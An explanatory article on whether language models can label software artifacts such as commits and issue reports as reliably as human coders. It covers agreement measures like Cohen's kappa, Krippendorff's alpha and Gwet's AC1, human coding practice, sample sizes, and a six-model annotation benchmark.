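# Can language models label software artifacts as reliably as people? Validating model labels against human coding

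## Labelling software artifacts and measuring agreement

Empirical software engineering studies how people build and maintain software, and much of it relies on the records developers leave as they work. A *commit* is a recorded change to a code base. It contains a *diff*, which shows the lines of code added and removed, and a short message from the developer about what changed or why. An *issue report* is an entry in a project's tracker in which a user or developer describes a bug, requests a feature or asks a question. A *review comment* is a remark a developer makes on a colleague's proposed change before the project accepts it, such as a request for a missing test.

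Large projects accumulate thousands of these texts, and researchers have to sort free text into categories before they can count it. To learn how much of a project's effort goes into fixing defects, for example, a researcher first has to decide whether each commit fixes one. *OLAF* (Imran and Zaman, 2026), a proposed framework for labelling software data with AI, lists some typical cases: issues marked as bugs, commit messages sorted by intent, and code comments in which developers admit to taking a shortcut. The person or model that assigns the labels is called an *annotator*. The written definitions and rules that the annotator follows are called a *codebook*.

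For decades, people labelled software artifacts. Researchers now often use large language models (LLMs) instead, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. To check a model's labels, researchers have people label some of the same items and compare the results. This requires a measure of agreement and categories that people and the model interpret in the same way.

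### Categories for software changes

Most schemes for sorting commits derive from *The Dimensions of Maintenance* (Swanson, 1976), which divided maintenance work into corrective, adaptive and perfective. Corrective changes repair defects. Adaptive changes keep a program usable when its environment changes, as when a company moves to a new operating system. Perfective changes improve a program that already works, for example by making it faster. According to the *Software Maintenance* chapter of SWEBOK, a reference guide to the profession, a later industry standard, IEEE 14764, added a fourth category, preventive maintenance, which removes faults before they cause a failure.

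Definitions of the maintenance categories differ on where new features belong. Bernstein, in *The Maintenance of Software Products*, a set of university lecture slides on the standard, classifies them as perfective maintenance. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, follow an older research convention and classify them as adaptive. Two annotators who have learned different versions of the scheme will disagree on every commit that adds a feature, such as a dark mode, even if both apply their definitions correctly. For that reason, Rahman and colleagues gave their human annotator and their language models the same category definitions.

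Researchers sort changes in this way to answer questions about cost and quality. A 1978 survey by Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins, summarised in *Distribution of Maintenance Categories* (Schach, 2003), classed 60.3% of maintenance effort as perfective and only 17.4% as corrective, meaning fixing bugs. The purpose of a change also affects what a researcher can conclude from it. If developers keep rewriting code to repair defects, the code was probably poor, whereas the same amount of rewriting to extend it may be a sign of success.

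Some developers label their own commits. Under Conventional Commits, a widely used convention for commit messages, each message starts with a type and a colon, such as "fix:" for a bug fix or "feat:" for a new feature. The convention allows other types too. *A First Look at Conventional Commits Classification*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, uses ten, including "docs" for documentation, "refactor" for restructuring code and "ci" for the scripts that build and test a project automatically. It maps "feat" roughly to adaptive maintenance, "fix" to corrective maintenance and the rest to kinds of perfective maintenance. Because software can parse the prefix, projects use it to generate release notes and pick the next version number.

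A prefix is good evidence of what the developer thought the commit was for, but it cannot serve as a *reference label*, the human label against which researchers score a model. Of 3,058 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, Zeng and colleagues found only 116 that had adopted the convention by 2023. In the other projects, a little under 10% of that year's commits followed the format anyway. The prefixes are also sometimes wrong. A developer of the database InfluxDB wrote "feat(storage): remove unnecessary lines from verify-wal test" for a commit that adds no feature and that Zeng and colleagues would class as "refactor". In 194 issues from the convention's own repository and 100 questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, they found that the most common difficulty was confusion over which type to use, which they attribute to vague and overlapping definitions.

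### Hand coding and its cheap substitute

Reference labels come from people who read the items, which is slow. Rahman and colleagues used 5,303 commits to study why developers later changed code that AI coding agents had written. At two minutes per commit, one person would need about 177 hours to label them all, and a second person would have to repeat at least part of the work to show that the labels did not depend on who assigned them. The researchers judged the full set too large to label by hand, and their first author labelled 789 commits, 618 of which ended up in the final data.

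Earlier studies in the same position mostly used keyword rules. Rahman and colleagues built a set of these rules as a baseline. Their program looks for a Conventional Commits prefix on the first line of the commit message and uses a lookup table to map it to a maintenance category. If there is no prefix, it looks for a tag in brackets such as "[fix]". If it finds neither, it checks the message against 86 text patterns in a fixed order, with corrective patterns first and preventive ones last, and assigns the category of the first match. Such rules are free to run and give the same answer every time.

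The rules also match words regardless of their meaning in the sentence. One commit, with the message "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow", restyles 128 lines of code so that an automatic style check will pass. The rules label it corrective maintenance because of the prefix, while two of the three language models in the study labelled it perfective. Across the labelled sample, the rules matched human judgement far less well than the models did. Running all three models on all 5,303 commits cost about $47. At that price, researchers no longer have to choose between careful labels for a few hundred items and crude labels for thousands, provided the models' labels are reliable.

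### Raw agreement and Cohen's κ

Take 200 commits that a person and a model have each labelled "fix" or "not fix".

| | Model: fix | Model: not fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: fix | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Person: not fix | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 55 | 145 | 200 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which the two labels match. Here it is (45 + 130) / 200 = 0.875.

Chance accounts for part of that figure. The person labelled 30% of the commits "fix" and the model labelled 27.5%. If they had assigned labels independently and at random at those rates, both would have chosen "fix" for 0.30 × 0.275 = 0.0825 of the commits and "not fix" for 0.70 × 0.725 = 0.5075, giving a total agreement of 0.59.

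*Cohen's kappa* (κ) measures how far the annotators got beyond that point:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. To get pₑ, one multiplies, for each category, the share of items that annotator A put there by the share that annotator B put there, and adds up the products. In the example κ = (0.875 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.70. The person and the model covered some 70% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. A κ of 1 means that they agreed on everything, 0 that they did no better than chance, and a negative value that they did worse.

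The chance agreement of 0.59 is hypothetical, since neither annotator was guessing. It is the agreement expected between two annotators who use each label as often as the real ones did but know nothing about the artifacts. Other assumptions about how uninformed annotators would behave give other values of pₑ. Most of the alternative coefficients differ from κ in how they calculate this term.

### More annotators, missing labels and ordered scales

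Cohen's κ is suitable only when two annotators have both labelled every item using unordered categories. A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale.

For three or more annotators, researchers often use *Fleiss' kappa*, which keeps the form of Cohen's formula but redefines pₒ and pₑ. Here, pₒ is the share of annotator pairs who agree on an item, averaged over all items. If two annotators call a commit a fix and a third does not, one of the three pairs agrees, so that commit contributes 1/3. To calculate pₑ, researchers pool everyone's labels, find each category's share of the total and add up the squares of those shares. Every item must have the same number of labels, though the labels need not come from the same people each time. Pooling ignores differences between annotators that Cohen's pₑ accounts for, such as one using "fix" more often than the other,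 so the two coefficients can differ slightly on the same data even with two annotators.

*Krippendorff's alpha* (α) is the most general of these coefficients. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out, it works for any number of annotators, with gaps in the data, and on ordered as well as unordered categories. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement that the researcher observes and Dₑ the disagreement that chance would produce:

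Dₒ = (1/n) × Σ o(c,k) × δ²(c,k)

Dₑ = 1 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ n(c) × n(k) × δ²(c,k)

Both sums run over every combination of two categories c and k. n(c) counts how often the label c occurs, and n counts all labels that share an item with at least one other label. o(c,k) counts how often c and k occur on the same item. If an item has m labels, each of its pairs counts for 1/(m − 1), which keeps items with many annotators from dominating the sums. δ² is the penalty for a mismatch. With unordered categories, it is 0 if the labels match and 1 otherwise. On a numerical scale, it can be the squared difference, so the penalty for confusing a 1 with a 5 is sixteen times the penalty for confusing a 1 with a 2.

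With two annotators and two categories, the formula simplifies to α = 1 − (n − 1) × (number of mismatched items) / (n₀ × n₁), where n₀ and n₁ are the number of labels in each category and n is their total. The 200 commits have 400 labels, 115 of them "fix" and 285 "not fix", and the annotators disagree on 25 commits. That gives α = 1 − (399 × 25) / (115 × 285), again about 0.70.

One of Krippendorff's examples shows how much the choice of penalty affects α. Four annotators rate twelve items from 1 to 5, and seven of the 48 possible ratings are missing. One item has only a single rating, which is excluded because there is no other rating to compare it with, leaving 40. The same ratings give an α of 0.743 if they are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as points on an evenly spaced scale. A researcher who asks a model to grade the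 severity of bugs from 1 to 5 should therefore choose the penalty before looking at the results.

### When one category is rare

Suppose now that the 200 commits come from a project where fixes are scarce. The person and the model both label 5 commits "fix", only the person labels another 12 "fix", only the model labels another 13 "fix", and neither does so for the remaining 170. They agree on 175 of 200 commits, so raw agreement is still 0.875. But the person uses "fix" for 8.5% of the commits and the model for 9%, and two annotators who choose "not fix" about nine times out of ten will agree most of the time regardless of what the commits contain. Chance agreement rises to 0.84 and κ drops to about 0.22. Switching to Krippendorff's α does not help, because it drops to the same value.

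Statisticians call this the *prevalence problem*, or the paradox of kappa. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an extreme example in which two raters classify 125 people as having or lacking a trait. They agree that 118 people have it, a raw agreement of 94.4%, but the Fleiss-type coefficient is −0.03, slightly worse than chance.

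To explain the drop, Gwet assumes two raters who make independent errors and are equally accurate on both categories. Their raw agreement then stays the same however common the trait is, but κ changes. For two raters who are each right 90% of the time, his formula gives a κ of 0.64 when half the items have the trait, 0.39 when one in ten does and 0.25 when one in twenty does. κ falls because the raters, though just as accurate, have fewer items on which to show that they can tell the categories apart.

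Only part of the fall in κ from 0.70 to 0.22 is an artefact of how rare fixes are in the second project. In the project with many fixes, the model found 45 of the 60 that the person had marked, or 75%. In the project with few, it found 5 of 17, or 29%. If it had found 13 of those 17, about the same share as in the first project, with the same 13 false alarms, κ would have been 0.56. Rarity alone therefore accounts for the drop from 0.70 to 0.56. The rest comes from the model missing most of the fixes, which the raw agreement of 0.875 does not show.

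Gwet's remedy is a coefficient called *AC1*. It has the same form as κ and a different idea of chance. Gwet reasons that two annotators agree by luck only when at least one of them is guessing, and that annotators guess on some items and not on others. He estimates the amount of guessing from how evenly the labels are spread. If π is the average share of items that the two annotators put in the "fix" category, his estimate is 4π(1 − π), which equals 1 when the labels split half and half and approaches 0 when nearly all of them go one way. A guess between two categories matches the other label half the time, so

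pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

This gives a chance agreement of 0.41 and an AC1 of 0.79 for the commits with many fixes, and a chance agreement of 0.16 and an AC1 of 0.85 for those with few fixes.

AC1 has thus gone *up* for a model that misses twelve fixes out of seventeen. A harsher test is a lazy model that answers "not fix" every time without reading anything. On the project with few fixes it scores as follows:

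| Measure | Many fixes | Few fixes | Few fixes, model always says "not fix" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.915 |
| Cohen's κ | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's α | 0.70 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| F1 for "fix" | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

The lazy model scores higher than the real one on both raw agreement and AC1. Gwet treats lopsided labels as a sign that annotators knew what they were doing, which may be fair for two trained clinicians looking for a rare disease. But a language model can also produce lopsided labels because it fails to recognize the rare category, and AC1 does not distinguish between these cases. AC1 is useful for showing that a low κ coexists with few disagreements overall, but a high AC1 alone is a poor reason to trust a model with a rare category.

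Current studies handle the problem in different ways. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to rate the engineering of AI agents on 40 points. Nearly every agent gets the same rating on several points, so the paper reports a Gwet-type coefficient alongside α. Rahman and colleagues met the problem in a part of their study that used no language model, when they tested a program they had written to decide whether an edit changed the structure of the code or only names, values and formatting. The program agreed with a person's labels on 93.7% of 383 edits, but κ was only 0.60 because most edits were structural.

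The sample contained only 26 edits that the program had labelled non-structural, too few to judge it by. They therefore had the annotator label 70 more of these, mixed with 30 structural ones so that the annotator could not infer the program's answer. The annotator agreed with 86.5% of the program's non-structural labels and 94.7% of its structural ones. These two percentages are far more informative than any single coefficient, and the extra labelling took only 100 items.

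Rare categories also make estimates of κ less certain. With 200 commits in each sample, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.58 to 0.81 for the sample with many fixes. The interval for the sample with few fixes is nearly twice as wide, from about 0.01 to 0.42.

### Accuracy, F1 and κ

Studies of model labels report accuracy, F1 and κ, sometimes as if they were interchangeable. Imran and Zaman note that some studies report only accuracy, which does not correct for chance agreement.

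*Accuracy* is the share of items on which the model matches the reference label. It is calculated the same way as raw agreement, but calling it accuracy assumes that the reference label is correct. A researcher can use it to work out how many of a model's labels would need changing to match the human ones.

*F1* measures agreement on one category at a time. *Precision* is the share of the model's "fix" labels that are right, and *recall* is the share of true fixes that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which equals twice the number of shared "fix" labels divided by the sum of that doubled number and the number of disagreements. With many fixes, precision is 0.82, recall 0.75 and F1 0.78. The calculation leaves out the 130 commits that neither annotator labelled "fix", so a large number of easy negatives cannot raise F1. This makes F1 the natural choice for finding the members of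 a category.

F1 depends on which category it is calculated for. In the project with few fixes, it is 0.29 for "fix" and 0.93 for "not fix". The plain average of the two, called macro-F1, is 0.61, while the average weighted by how often the person used each label is 0.88. If a paper reports "F1" without further detail, the figure could be any of these four.

κ treats the two annotators alike and assumes that neither is right. It tells a researcher how much better the pair agrees than their labelling habits alone would predict. This is why people use it to compare one human with another, and why it suits a comparison between a model and a person whose own labels may contain mistakes. What it leaves out is the direction of the errors: a model that invents fixes and a model that overlooks them can end up with the same κ.

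### Verbal scales and fitness for a purpose

Many authors translate κ into an adjective, usually with the scale from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch introduced these names to discuss one example, in which neurologists in Winnipeg and New Orleans diagnosed multiple sclerosis from the same patients' records. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" in the same passage. The statistics guide *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints their scale beside a slightly different one by Altman, and adds that what counts as good agreement depends on what the assessment is for.

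Researchers nonetheless use these labels as thresholds. For a reference set to monitor a model over time, Imran and Zaman call for expert labels with "substantial" agreement, such as κ ≥ 0.6. Such a cut-off helps in planning a study, but the data are usually not precise enough to justify it. The interval for the commits with many fixes, 0.58 to 0.81, runs from "moderate" to the edge of "almost perfect".

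The adjective is also not enough to tell whether the labels are good enough for a particular use. In the project with few fixes, where κ is 0.22 and agreement is "fair", the person found 17 fixes and the model 18. A researcher who wanted only the proportion of fixes would get 9% from the model and 8.5% from the person, a negligible difference, because the model's misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. A researcher who wanted to trace each fix back to the change that introduced the bug would start from 18 commits, 13 of them wrong. In the project with many fixes, κ is 0.70 and agreement is "substantial", but the model's estimate of the proportion is further off, at 27.5% compared with the person's 30%.

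## How human reference labels are made and how far people agree

Researchers need to know how far people agree with each other before they can judge a model's labels. A κ of 0.65 between a model and a person is about as good as can be expected if two people labelling the same commits reach only 0.60, but it is poor if they reach 0.90. How far people agree depends on how researchers organise the human coding.

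Researchers usually start with a draft codebook, try it on a small pilot sample, compare results and revise it. At least two people then label the main sample without seeing each other's answers. The researchers calculate agreement from these labels before turning conflicting labels into a single reference label, a step called *adjudication*.

### Writing the codebook

Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, read 7,401 issue reports from five open-source Java projects to find out how many of those labeled as bugs were something else. Their codebook is a list of short rules. A report is a bug if it describes a null pointer exception (a crash caused by trying to use an object that does not exist), a feature request if it asks for new functionality, and an improvement if it asks for more or fewer log messages. Annotators read the report and its comments first, and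 the code change only if the problem is still unclear. If no rule applies and the code does not help, the report keeps its original category.

That default works against the paper's own conclusion, because it counts every doubtful case as correctly filed. Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2026) used a similar rule in *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, which sorted software engineering research papers by their stance towards AI. They expected few papers to question the prevailing approach to AI, so they assigned genuine ties to that category. The category was still rare, and the tie rule can't explain why, since it could only add papers to it.

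Definitions that people find workable can still have gaps. In *Noisy Issues, Noisy Results*, Asad, Yasir and colleagues (2026) adapted the wording of Herzig's categories for a language model. One category covered all "issues regarding test cases", so it was unclear whether a report of a broken test belonged there or under bugs. They added a rule that repairs to broken tests count as bugs.

Categories may also fit one kind of project but not another. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) reports that some Conventional Commits types change meaning in repositories of plugins for AI coding agents. Two of the paper's authors found this by reading 700 commits. They formed initial categories on part of the sample, then coded the rest independently.

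The codebook should stay fixed after the pilot. Saghi and colleagues froze their definitions and boundary rules before they produced the final labels. If a rule changes partway through labeling, the early and late items follow different schemes, and someone has to recheck the early ones. Manual inspection takes a lot of time. Herzig and colleagues spent about four minutes on each inspection and 725 hours in total.

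### Agreement before and after discussion

Faragó, Färber and Petrov (2023), in *A Full-fledged Commit Message Quality Checker Based on Machine Learning*, show that agreement depends on when it is measured. Five developers, each with at least eight years in industry, rated on a four-point scale how well commit messages explained what had changed and why. They began as a group, rating the same 404 commits and discussing them at length, and κ rose from 0.42 to 0.72. They recorded what they had learned in an annotation guide, then rated further commits in pairs, without seeing each other's ratings or discussing individual conflicts. In this phase, κ averaged 0.63.

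Of the three figures, 0.63 is the best one to compare a model with. The 0.42 comes from people who had not yet settled what the task was. The 0.72 comes from people who had discussed the commits with one another, and Faragó and colleagues do not specify whether these raters re-rated the same commits or rated new ones. If they re-rated the same commits, part of the rise comes from experts adopting a colleague's answer. Annotators who keep talking until they agree will reach a κ of 1 on any task, however ambiguous.

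A model takes no part in that discussion. Its position is that of a trained person working alone with the guide, and two such people reached 0.63. A model that agreed with one of these experts at 0.66 would look worse than human next to the first benchmark and slightly better than human next to the second. (A fair comparison also has to keep the person who stands in for the model out of the reference label.)

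Discussion is still useful. Agreement in the pairwise phase was well above the initial 0.42, which suggests that the experts had learned to interpret the task in a similar way and could apply that interpretation to new commits. They also met three times during the annotation to discuss patterns of disagreement. Such meetings do not harm the measurement as long as nobody changes earlier ratings.

Independent coding also has to cover the right items. In the study by Herzig and colleagues, one author classified all 7,401 reports. A second author, who could not see the first author's new categories, reclassified only the 3,093 reports that the first considered misfiled. They disagreed on 340 of these, or 11%, which means they agreed on 89%, although the paper reports 94%. Nobody rechecked the other 4,308 reports, so neither figure describes agreement on the whole set. Herzig and colleagues therefore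 treat their count of misfiled reports as a lower bound.

### Breaking ties

Annotators who disagree can talk until they reach a consensus, ask a third person, or go with the majority if three or more people labeled the item. A senior coder or a committee can also rule on the conflict. Instead of choosing one label, researchers can mark the item "unclear", keep several labels for it, or drop it.

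These choices affect the results. Suppose annotators A and B label 100 commits as fixes, features or refactoring. They agree on 80 (30 fixes, 40 features and 10 refactorings). B labels the other 20 as refactoring, while A labels 12 of them as fixes and 8 as features. Their κ is 0.69, which is respectable.

| Rule for the 20 disputed commits | Fix | Feature | Refactoring | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
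| A is senior and decides | 42% | 48% | 10% | – |
| B is senior and decides | 30% | 40% | 30% | – |
| A third rater sides with each of them half the time | 36% | 44% | 20% | – |
| Disputed commits become "unclear" | 30% | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Disputed commits keep both labels | 42% | 48% | 30% | – |
| Disputed commits drop out | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% | – |

The share of refactoring ranges from 10% to 30% on the same data. Where commits keep both labels, the shares add up to 120%. Discussing disagreements would give a result between the first two rows, depending on which rater was more persuasive. A third rater does not always resolve a disagreement, because with three categories all three raters may choose differently.

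In real data, a result can depend heavily on how undecided cases are counted. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020) reviews an attempt by Herzig and Zeller to count how many of 3,047 bug-fixing commits were *tangled*, meaning that they mixed unrelated changes. They found 298 tangled commits and 251 untangled ones, and could not decide about the other 2,498. Dropping the undecided commits gives a tangling rate of 54%, counting them all as untangled gives 10%, and counting them all as tangled gives 92%.

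Another drawback of dropping items is that it removes the hard ones. Faragó and colleagues removed 18% of the commits their experts rated, because the experts disagreed or one of them had marked the commit as uncertain. The remaining 808 are good training data, but a model's score on them doesn't show how well it handles difficult commits. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), a study of how developers revise code written by AI agents, excluded commits with ambiguous descriptions before coding began and drew replacements. Its κ of 0.82 therefore applies only to clearly described commits. Herbold and colleagues, by contrast, did not let annotators skip a bug, partly to keep the sample from drifting towards easy cases.

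The best rule for resolving a disagreement depends on why the annotators disagreed. If one of them overlooked something, discussion will usually correct the mistake. If the item fits two categories equally well, discussion produces a label that looks more certain than it should, and "unclear" or a double label is more accurate. Researchers who keep the individual labels can apply a different rule later. Saghi and colleagues did not construct a consensus label and reported agreement separately for each pair of annotators.

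### Agreement on commits

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examines how widely developers on GitHub use AI coding agents. In the first of the study's two manual checks, two authors checked each of 399 commits that their software had flagged, to confirm that an agent had contributed. They disagreed on 40 commits (10%). In 16 of these, one said yes and the other no, and in the other 24, one of them was unsure.

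The second task was to sort commits by purpose. Of 790 commits made with the agent Claude Code, 513 already had a Conventional Commits prefix, which the researchers accepted. Two authors sorted the other 277 into seven types by reading each commit's message and diff. They agreed on 250, again about 90%, and settled the remaining 27 by discussion.

Herbold and colleagues studied a harder question on a much larger scale, recruiting 64 people to label 289,904 changed lines in 3,498 bug-fixing commits. Four people independently labeled each line as part of the fix or as something else, such as a test, documentation, refactoring or an unrelated improvement. A label became the reference if at least three of them chose it. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' κ, was 0.67. On 8.9% of the lines, no label received three votes and at least one person considered the line part of the fix. In production code,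 which excludes tests and examples, the figure was 14.3%.

Carelessness explains only part of this disagreement. When three people gave a line the same label and the fourth differed, Herbold and colleagues counted the fourth label as a mistake. By that measure, 9% of labels in production code are mistakes. If mistakes were random, two of the four people would mislabel the same line about 4% of the time, far less than the 14.3% of lines in dispute. The rest must be real differences of opinion, and they limit how precisely anyone can describe the data. For example, the fix accounts for 49.2% of changed production lines if none of the disputed lines belong to it, and 63.5% if all of them do.

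The annotators in this study also saw suggestions, because the labelling tool pre-filled some labels. They were told not to trust these and evidently followed that instruction, since 21.6% of the 23,682 lines that the tool had marked as refactoring ended up with "bug fix" as the consensus label. But suggestions can still inflate agreement if several people accept the same wrong one.

| Study | What people labelled | Independent labels per item | Agreement |
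|---|---|---|---|
| Faragó and colleagues | Quality of commit messages | 2 | κ = 0.63 |
| Robbes and colleagues | Whether an agent contributed to a commit | 2 | 90% |
| Robbes and colleagues | Purpose of commits without a prefix | 2 | 90% |
| Herbold and colleagues | Role of each changed line in a bug fix | 4 | κ = 0.67 |
| *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* | Reasons for developers' changes, ambiguous commits excluded | 2 | κ = 0.82 |
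| Asad and colleagues | Type of issue report | 2 | α = 0.84 |

### Agreement on bug reports

Several teams have estimated how many reports filed as bugs are not bugs. Herzig and colleagues concluded that 33.8% were not. For *Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019), two researchers independently labelled 11,295 such reports from 38 projects of the Apache Software Foundation, and a committee of three resolved their disagreements. In the median project, 42.3% of the reports were not bugs, and most of those were requests for improvements. Asad and colleagues hand-labelled 382 reports from five research data sets. Their agreement was α = 0.842, and their consensus was that 120 of the reports (31%) were not bugs.

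These results are fairly close, but all three teams worked within the same tradition. Asad and colleagues used Herzig's guidelines, and the Apache study was meant to replicate Herzig's result. *A Bug or a Suggestion?* (2019) gives a rough estimate of only 10% to 15% for its own collection of GitHub issues. It also cites a study by Wright and colleagues that found between 499 and 587 misclassified bugs among 59,447 reports for the database MySQL, about 1%. Some variation is expected because projects differ in how carefully they file reports, but the paper suggests that reviewers' differing standards are also part of the reason. A high α within one team shows that its members interpret the codebook in the same way, but a team with another codebook may classify the same reports differently and agree among themselves just as well.

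### Why annotators disagree

Short messages are one cause of disagreement. In the commit-message study, the messages on which experts disagreed averaged 171 characters, against 253 for those on which they agreed. Experts have to infer more when a message is short, and their inferences differ.

The information an annotator lacks often exists somewhere else. Many of the 40 disagreements over agents' involvement arose because one annotator had found evidence that the other had not, in some cases in the *pull request*, the page where developers propose and discuss a set of changes. After the two authors had settled on eight commits as false alarms in adjudication, another annotator reviewed them and found information that would have reversed three. When the same team checked files instead of commits, 12 of the 28 disagreements arose because one person found a file that the other recorded as missing,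 since some files had moved in the meantime. Researchers can prevent many of these problems by giving every annotator the same material. A model needs that material too, because if it sees only the commit message, its labels are not comparable with those of a person who has read the pull request.

Mixed commits, which contain more than one kind of change, are hard to label because most schemes allow only one label per commit. Robbes and colleagues note that when a developer adds a feature and its tests in one commit, it normally counts as a feature, so the statistics leave out the tests. Faragó and colleagues had the same difficulty when they rated commit messages. Their experts agreed to rate a mixed commit positively only if the message gave reasons for all the changes or if the extra changes were minor tidying. The share of mixed commits varies. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of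 a code base written entirely by AI, counts 14 out of 210 and leaves them whole because they are so few and hard to split.

Finally, categories overlap. One report in Herzig's data is a complaint that a project spells "Transaction" as "Trasaction" ten times across two source files. Under Herzig's rules, correcting typos in code is an improvement, while renaming variables or methods is refactoring, so both labels are defensible if the misspelled word is part of a name. The human annotators chose refactoring. A researcher who only wants to separate bugs from everything else can remove the disagreement by merging the two categories. The overlap that Herbold and colleagues found is harder to remove, because their annotators mostly disagreed over whether a line was part of the fix, a refactoring or an unrelated improvement, which is what the study was meant to find out.

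### How many items to label

Many studies label about 385 items. The number comes from the standard formula for estimating a proportion:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here e is the margin of error, p is the expected proportion, and z is a constant that depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). Researchers who do not know p set it to 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.16, which rounds up to 385. If the sample comes from a collection of N items, researchers can divide n by 1 + (n − 1)/N. For the roughly 55,000 issues that Asad and colleagues sampled from, this gives 382, the number they labelled.

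According to the sample-size formula, if a researcher draws 385 commits at random and labels them correctly, the share of fixes in the sample will be within 5 percentage points of the true share 95% of the time. The formula has no term for agreement between labelers, but Faragó and colleagues used it to set the size of their group phase, which was meant to measure κ.

The precision of κ depends on how often annotators agree and how common each category is. In the previous section, the project with many fixes had a κ of 0.70 and the project with few fixes had a κ of 0.22. If each had 385 commits instead of 200, with the same proportions, the 95% interval would run from 0.62 to 0.77 for the first project and from 0.07 to 0.37 for the second. The second interval is too wide to tell a nearly useless annotator from a mediocre one.

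Estimates are least precise for rare categories. If 2% of commits are of some type, a random sample of 385 will contain about eight of them. If a model finds six of the eight, its recall is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 97%. Robbes and colleagues used a version of the sample-size formula for seven categories at once, with a stricter confidence level, and got 759 commits. They labelled 790, and only nine of those changed code style.

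Collecting 50 examples of a 2% category by random sampling would take about 2,500 commits, or 83 hours per annotator at two minutes each. It takes less time to sample more heavily where the category is likely to occur, for instance among commits that a keyword search or a model has flagged, as long as the sample also includes some unflagged commits. The researcher then has to weight the two groups by their real size before reporting overall shares or κ. If flagged commits make up 5% of a project and half of the sample, the unweighted figures give them ten times their real share. A researcher who plans to use a formal test of whether a model may replace an annotator should work out how many items that test needs before the labelling starts.

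## A benchmark of six models on ten annotation tasks

Researchers need each person's separate ratings to compare a model with a single human rater. Such data are scarce because many teams publish only the final label after resolving disagreements. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) found five suitable data sets, covering ten labelling tasks, for their paper *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* They had six language models do the same tasks and measured how closely the models and people agreed. The paper won a distinguished paper award at MSR 2025, a conference on mining software repositories.

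### Tasks, prompts and pairwise agreement

Four of the tasks concern *code summaries*, short descriptions of what a function does. An earlier team had paid experienced programmers $60 an hour to rate 420 summaries of 210 functions. People wrote some of the summaries and a program wrote the others. At least three programmers rated each summary, choosing "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" or "strongly disagree" for each of four statements: that the summary was accurate, that it was adequate (it contained all the important information), that it was concise, and that it was similar to another summary of the same function.

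Another three tasks use 786 pairs of Java methods. For each pair, three people judged whether the two methods had the same goal, performed the same operations and had the same effects.

The last three tasks come from three separate data sets. In the first, eleven people rated how well the names of 40 variables fitted their values, on a scale from 1 to 5. A variable called "name" that holds the number 2.5 scores badly, because a reader expects text. In the second, at least two people decided whether each of 1,000 sentences about software requirements stated a cause and its effect. In the third, two people decided whether a code change had resolved a warning from a static analysis tool, a program that looks for likely errors in code without running it. They labelled each warning "open", "closed" or "unknown". To limit costs, Ahmed and colleagues used a random 200 of the 1,306 warnings.

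The researchers tested six models. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were their developers' best closed models at the time, and GPT-3.5 was an older closed model. Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B are *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and rerun. Each model received the instructions that the human raters had followed, plus three or four labelled examples, which made the prompts *few-shot*. In early trials, *zero-shot* prompts, which contain no examples, produced labels that agreed poorly with people's, even on tasks where few-shot prompts worked well. The wording differed slightly between people and models because the researchers removed negations from the questions on adequacy and conciseness.

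They then calculated Krippendorff's α for every pair of annotators, using only the items that both had rated. An annotator could be a person, a model or a control program that picked labels at random. Models and people were therefore assessed in the same way, by comparing each with one individual at a time. The calculation treats labels as unordered. Using the ordered version of α where it applied made a negligible difference.

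### Where the models came close to people

The table shows the average α for each kind of pair. The model figures cover only Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.

| Task | Person and person | Person and model | Model and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: accuracy | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Summary: adequacy | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Summary: conciseness | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Summary: similarity | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
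| Name-value consistency | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Causality | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Java methods: goals | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Java methods: operations | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Java methods: effects | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Static analysis warnings | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

On the goals of Java methods, the models came within 0.06 of human agreement, at a level most researchers would accept from people. On name-value consistency, the gap was only 0.03, much smaller than the differences among the human raters, whose pairwise agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.77. When rating the accuracy of summaries, the models agreed with people more than people agreed with one another. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a powerful model tends to reproduce the majority opinion in its training data, which would make it closer to most raters than a person with unusual standards would be.

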